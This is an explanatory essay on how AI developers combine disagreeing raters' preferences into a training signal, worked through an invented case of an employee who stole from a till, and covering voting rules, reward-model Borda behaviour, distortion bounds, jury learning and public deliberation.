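When raters disagree about the till case, a developer needs a rule for combining their answers into one training signal. The choice of rule can determine what the model advises. In an invented case below, applying three ordinary voting rules to the same raters' answers leads to dismissal under one rule, a warning under another and an informal talk under the third. No rule is best for every purpose, so the choice depends on why the developer is asking raters.

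### What a rater's judgment is for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, they apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule them freely. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. In the third, they have authority as representatives of the public. Their decision, like a legislature's vote, gives the developer a reason to follow it even if he thinks it is mistaken.

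Each role calls for different raters, questions and ways of handling disagreement. The questions about the till are invented.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer fits our policy better? | As error, so a majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Which answer is more likely to prevent another theft? | Mostly as error |
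| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Which answer would most people here think fair? | As part of the finding, so keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a representative of the public, which answer should the model give? | As a real conflict that needs a fair decision rule |

InstructGPT is an example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's early work was closer to evidence, because it mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement.

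Problems arise when a developer mixes the roles. If he recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with him, the panel is no longer representative. If the instructions only ask for the more "harmless" answer, one rater may guess at company policy while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne suggests this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. A company could also claim that the public chose its model's values while keeping control of the result, which would shift the blame for harsh advice onto people who had no power to decide.

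The till case involves several of these roles. We can treat whether a warning prevents further thefts as a factual question, and whether local people regard dismissal as normal as a question about a community. What the employee deserves is harder to classify. Coyne argues that only extension and authority are suitable where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Someone who believes in objective moral facts could reply that what people deserve is one of them, and that raters provide evidence about it. They would still need a way to tell which raters are good judges of what people deserve, and no agreed test exists.

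Extension keeps responsibility with the company, but it lets a few employees decide how severe the advice given to millions of managers is. Authority would be more democratic, but ordinary paid raters don't have it. To have it, according to Coyne, they would have to be a random or representative group, and the company would have to agree to be bound by their judgments. He recommends separate procedures for separate questions, but leaves open how to weigh the results against each other.

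### Should public opinion decide how much to punish?

Giving raters authority assumes that the public should have a say in how severely people are punished. The legal scholar Paul Robinson, whose ranking experiments found strong agreement about which wrongdoers deserve more punishment, defends this view for criminal law. He argues, in his theory of "empirical desert", that the law should punish according to the community's shared intuitions about what offenders deserve rather than a philosopher's theory.

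In *140 Characters of Justice?*, Ravid and Dror review the arguments for and against letting the public's sense of justice shape punishment. Supporters give three reasons. People are more likely to trust and obey a law that matches their sense of justice. Such a law also deters crime cheaply through stigma, which a conviction carries only if the public agrees that the act was wrong. And since the state prosecutes crimes on the public's behalf, the public should take part in deciding the response. Robinson adds that ordinary people often choose lighter sentences than the law prescribes. This is compatible with polls in which many Americans say the justice system is too soft, since people often answer a general question differently from one about a described case.

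Critics of public involvement point to "penal populism", in which politicians compete to promise harsher punishment. By 1979, almost half of American states had passed mandatory minimum sentences, mainly for repeat offenders and gun crimes. Prison populations kept growing in the early 1980s even when reported crime fell, and by 1992 both main presidential candidates were campaigning as tough on crime. Defenders reply that these laws reflected what politicians thought would win votes, not what people choose when they consider a case. They also doubt that a board of experts would stay out of politics. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on how public opinion is measured, and small changes in wording can change the results substantially.

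Prejudice is a more serious objection. Ravid and Dror analysed thousands of tweets about four prominent American criminal cases and found that calls for deserved punishment often came with racist or misogynist remarks. Twitter users are a poor sample of the public, but an experiment by Albrecht and Nadler also found evidence of prejudice. Participants added about two years to a driver's sentence when they learned that he was in the country unlawfully. Asking more people would not remove this increase, because averaging preserves a prejudice that most raters share.

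A minority also can't protect itself by voting. If a tenth of raters belong to a group that employers often suspect of theft, and opinions divide along group lines, they will lose every majority vote. Coyne notes that a developer who wants evidence or representation may therefore have reason to give such a group's judgments extra weight.

Legal systems deal with these dangers partly by limiting what public opinion can decide. Legislatures set maximum sentences, and courts protect the right to a fair trial, however angry people are about a particular defendant. Retributivists who treat desert as an upper limit on punishment would add that a majority's wishes can't justify exceeding it. A developer could similarly remove some answers before raters see them, such as advice to punish an employee without hearing her side or to treat her more harshly because of her race. Raters would still face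 the harder choice between a warning and a dismissal, both of which may be lawful.

Robinson's theory is of limited help with that choice. Its first two benefits depend on people obeying the criminal law, and advice to one shop manager has little effect on that. The third depends on the state acting in the public's name, which the manager doesn't do. The agreement Robinson found is also about how wrongdoers should rank against each other, not how severely each should be punished. A model can rely on shared intuitions to treat the theft of 4,000 dollars more severely than the theft of 400, but they don't establish that someone should lose her job for stealing 400 dollars.

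### One case, six rules

Suppose raters consider three responses to the theft: dismissal, a formal warning and an informal talk. Their invented rankings are as follows.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Dismissal | Warning | Talk |
| 35% | Talk | Warning | Dismissal |
| 25% | Warning | Talk | Dismissal |

Six common rules give these results:

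| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The answer with the most first choices wins | Dismissal, with 40% |
| Instant runoff | Drop the answer with the fewest first choices, pass its votes to those raters' next choice, and repeat | Talk, which beats dismissal 60 to 40 after the warning drops out |
| Pairwise majority | An answer wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others | Warning, which beats dismissal 60 to 40 and talk 65 to 35 |
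| Borda count | Two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, averaged over raters | Warning, with 1.25 (talk 0.95, dismissal 0.80) |
| Median | Line raters up by the severity of their first choice and take the middle one | Warning |
| Proportional sampling | Give each answer as often as raters put it first | Dismissal 40%, talk 35%, warning 25% |

Plurality does worst here because it selects the answer that 60 percent of raters rank last. Instant runoff avoids that, but it eliminates the warning for having few first choices, even though a majority prefers the warning to either alternative. The warning is the strongest candidate for the group's choice, although only a quarter of raters think it is the best response.

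Such conflicts between rules are not unusual. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three respected rules each put a different option first. They argue that developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

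The theory's most famous result, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, is that no rule for ranking three or more options has every property we might want. Suppose a rule accepts any set of individual rankings and always produces a consistent group ranking. Suppose also that it ranks A above B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that such a rule must always copy the same person's ranking. Developers usually avoid this by giving up the last requirement, so people's opinions of an informal talk can affect whether the group ranking places dismissal above a warning.

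Proportional sampling has a different problem. If a thousand managers describe the same theft, the model will recommend dismissal to about 400 of them, a talk to 350 and a warning to 250. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for varied answers to controversial questions, since any single answer leaves out considerations on one side. That makes sense for an essay about the death penalty. But an employee who loses her job could object that someone else did the same thing and kept their job because of a random number, even though both had the same chance beforehand. Human managers also differ, but they can at least give reasons for their decisions.

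### Why pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

Developers who pool raters' comparisons may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard reward model training ranks answers by their Borda counts when raters disagree because of information the model isn't given. They call this information "hidden context". A rater's identity is one example, because the model is given only the question and the answers.

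The proof is easier to follow with the till case. The reward model gives each answer one score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted win rate. If an answer wins more comparisons than its score predicts, training raises the score, and if it wins fewer, training lowers it. The process settles when, for every answer,

average predicted win rate against the others = average actual win rate against the others.

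With three answers, each answer's actual win rate is its Borda count divided by two. The warning beats dismissal 60 percent of the time and talk 65 percent of the time, an average of 62.5 percent, or half its Borda count of 1.25. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the Borda counts.

| Answer | Actual win rate against the other two | Score after training |
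|---|---|---|
| Warning | 62.5% | 0.34 |
| Talk | 47.5% | −0.07 |
| Dismissal | 40% | −0.27 |

These scores match the averages but not every comparison. They predict that the warning beats dismissal 65 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60, and that it beats talk 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 65. If developers then train a model that starts out equally likely to give each answer, with the penalty β set to 0.1, it will recommend the warning about 98 percent of the time.

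A Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a smaller majority ranks first. Suppose instead that 55 percent of raters rank dismissal first, the warning second and talk last, while 45 percent rank the warning first, talk second and dismissal last. The warning wins the Borda count by 1.45 to 1.10, even though most raters prefer dismissal. Some people will see this as a sensible compromise, while others will say the majority should get its way or that the rule favours bland answers.

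Many developers unknowingly reverse this result through what looks like routine data cleaning. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, they often replace the raters' split on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Dismissal wins both of its contests 55 to 45, so it ranks first, and the advice changes from a warning to dismissal.

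The Borda result also depends on which answers the model wrote. If talk were not on the list, dismissal would beat the warning 55 to 45. If we instead replace talk with a clumsier version of the warning, which everybody likes slightly less than the original, the rankings stay the same and the original warning still wins. A model that writes many versions of one kind of advice can therefore raise the score of the best version.

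Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, and proved that this keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added. But someone has to decide what counts as a near-copy. A program that compares wording would rate dismissal with a police report and dismissal without one as very similar, even though the difference matters greatly to the employee.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the second example, the 55 percent who want dismissal could pretend to prefer talk to the warning. Dismissal would then win with 1.10 points, ahead of talk with 1.00 and the warning with 0.90. This would take coordination, and most paid raters have little reason to attempt it. It is more likely when the raters are volunteers with a cause.

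Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. In an example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters say how severe the response should be, from 0 to 10. Two say 6, and the third thinks 3 is right. If he says 3, the average is 5, but if he says 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what he wants. The median is 6 either way.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can be adjusted independently. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. A real reward model may therefore only roughly rank answers by Borda count.

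### When some people care much more than others

None of these rules accounts for how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to stop mentioning the grants, which benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who needed the information.

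The same can happen with punishment. Suppose raters value each answer from 0 to 1:

| Share of raters | Value of dismissal | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone always picks the answer they value more, dismissal wins 60 to 40, even though a warning has nearly twice the average value. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this kind of loss distortion and define it as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the trained model achieves. In this example the ratio is 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9.

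Inconsistent raters can improve the result. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score difference of k × v. Here v is the value of dismissal minus the value of a warning to that rater, and k measures how reliably the rater picks the answer they value more. With k = 5, the nearly indifferent 60 percent pick dismissal only 62 percent of the time, while the other 40 percent almost never do. The warning now wins 62 to 38 overall, because the first group's inconsistent choices reflect how weakly they prefer dismissal.

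Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This is about 1.08 when k is 1, 2.5 when k is 5 and 5 when k is 10. With k = 5, even the best method might achieve only about 39 percent of the possible average value. The worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad when k is large, and it can be far worse when developers also require the model to stay close to its starting point. These guarantees cover the least favourable set of raters, so they don't predict the typical case.

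A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible guarantee. It looks for a model whose answers would, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against any rival model's answers, instead of giving each answer a score. If one answer beats every other, as the warning does in the first example, the model always gives that answer. In the 55 to 45 example it would always recommend dismissal, so the method doesn't protect raters in the minority.

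Sometimes majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no answer beats all the others. Nash learning then picks among them at random, which means identical employees are again treated unequally. Such cycles can't occur if every rater has an ideal severity and likes answers less the further they are from it. That assumption is plausible when the options are a talk, a warning and dismissal, but less so when they are an apology, repayment and a transfer to another shop.

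Developers could also collect more comparisons from each rater. With only one per rater, they can't tell whether a population is indifferent or sharply divided. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to determine how different kinds of preference are distributed.

But measuring intensity could lead a model to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. For punishment, these would include people who find any leniency outrageous. Distortion also counts only the satisfaction of the people whose preferences the developer is trying to serve. A rater who wants the employee dismissed gains very little from the dismissal, while the employee loses her income. A model could achieve a perfect score and still treat her unjustly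 unless people in her position are counted.

### Choosing whose judgments count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers decide explicitly whose opinions a model should follow. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. A developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men with certain political views. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's label, averages the labels within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

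The researchers tested this on toxic comments. Sixteen online community moderators each designed a jury, and these juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the original dataset. Using them changed about 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mainly where raters disagreed. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that didn't account for who was rating. Nobody has shown that the system works as well for advice about punishment.

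A jury for the till case could include shop workers, managers and victims of theft. This would make the choice of raters visible, so outsiders could challenge it. But a developer could also pack the jury with punitive people, or use it to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They also point out that the system needs personal information about raters, which could leak, and that members of the same group often disagree with each other.

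Coyne cites jury learning as an example of giving raters authority. This seems generous, because he also says that raters gain authority by being a random or representative sample, and in jury learning the developer picks the jury. The jurors also never discuss the case, and a model predicts most of their verdicts.

Another approach is to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a model this way, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. If we use the Borda points as a rough measure of satisfaction in the first example, the warning wins again because it gives every group at least 1 point, while dismissal gives two groups 0 and talk gives one group 0.

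The rule can also let a very small group decide the outcome. Suppose 98 percent of raters value a warning at 1 and dismissal at 0.2, while 2 percent value a warning at 0.1 and dismissal at 1. The lowest satisfaction is 0.1 with a warning and 0.2 with dismissal, so the rule recommends dismissal even though 98 percent of raters prefer a warning. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the groups include only raters, the rule protects the least satisfied raters, who may not be at risk of losing a job.

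Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious method that doesn't require groups. Their reward models estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and judge it by the low end of that range, which penalises divisive answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. The two cautious versions did so for 20 and 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. For the till, such a model would probably favour the warning. But it would penalise any contested answer, including one that a minority opposed for bad reasons.

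A developer could also give different groups of users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the work on distortion to models that have some information about their users, such as account settings. Its method trains one model to adapt its answers to each user's groups, even when the groups overlap, and gives every group the best possible guarantee on distortion. The researchers tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture of answers.

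Coffee is an easier case than punishment because the person who chooses it also drinks it. If the model learned that managers in one region preferred severe punishments, it would satisfy them by recommending dismissal, and the employees there would lose their jobs. Conitzer and colleagues consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, as diners who can't agree on a restaurant might split up. The employee and her manager can't split up, because one decision has to apply to both.

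### Setting out several views

A model could describe the disagreement instead of choosing one judgment. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules that select several answers to represent the range of opinion, and then combining those answers into one response. The manager might read that some people would dismiss the employee because they could no longer trust her with cash, others would warn her and ask her to repay the money, and others would first find out why she took it.

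This leaves the decision to the manager and may remind him of an option he had missed. But a manager who arrives angry can pick the harshest option and feel that the model's answer justifies it, and one who asked for a recommendation may still not know what to do. The developer also still faces the problem of aggregation, because something has to determine which views make the list, and this affects whether dismissal looks moderate next to "call the police" or severe next to "do nothing".

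The model may also produce too little variety, as the models Zhang and colleagues examined often did. A list drawn from such answers could present three versions of a warning as the full range of opinion.

Reward models that estimate a range of scores could help a developer decide when to use such a list. When Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed comparisons based on helpfulness with those based on harmlessness, the share of variation that one type of model could explain fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. The drop revealed a conflict that nobody had labelled. A wide range of scores for "dismiss her" might similarly show that raters disagree, but not whether they disagree about theft, evidence or what "dismiss" involves.

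### Letting the public discuss it first

All these methods take raters' judgments as they are, whereas public deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds first. Ravid and Dror report that people's first reactions to crime are mostly retributive, but that well-informed people can also weigh the practical consequences of punishment. The experiment by Rose and colleagues supports this, since the research summary on deterrence softened participants' choices. However, it tested only the effect of information, and discussion also exposes people to group pressure. Gordon and colleagues mention that a known problem with real juries is polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group towards a more extreme position.

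*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* mentions the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps groups converge on a shared position. If developers used such a mediator to settle how an AI model should treat wrongdoers, they would need to check that the mediator's own leanings on punishment didn't shape the agreement.

No public panel could discuss the thousands of comparisons that preference training needs, so deliberation is better suited to writing principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles, and a model applies them. Coyne interprets this as a mixture of authority and evidence. The public decides the principles, and the model uses its training to work out what they mean.

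Members of such a panel might all agree that punishment should be proportionate, because each could interpret the word differently. The model would then have to decide which punishments are proportionate, a decision the panel had avoided. A more specific principle would leave less for the model to decide: "For a first theft of less than 500 dollars, recommend a warning and repayment unless the employee threatened someone." The panel would find this harder to agree on, and would still have to decide whether it covered a nurse who took medicine worth the same amount.
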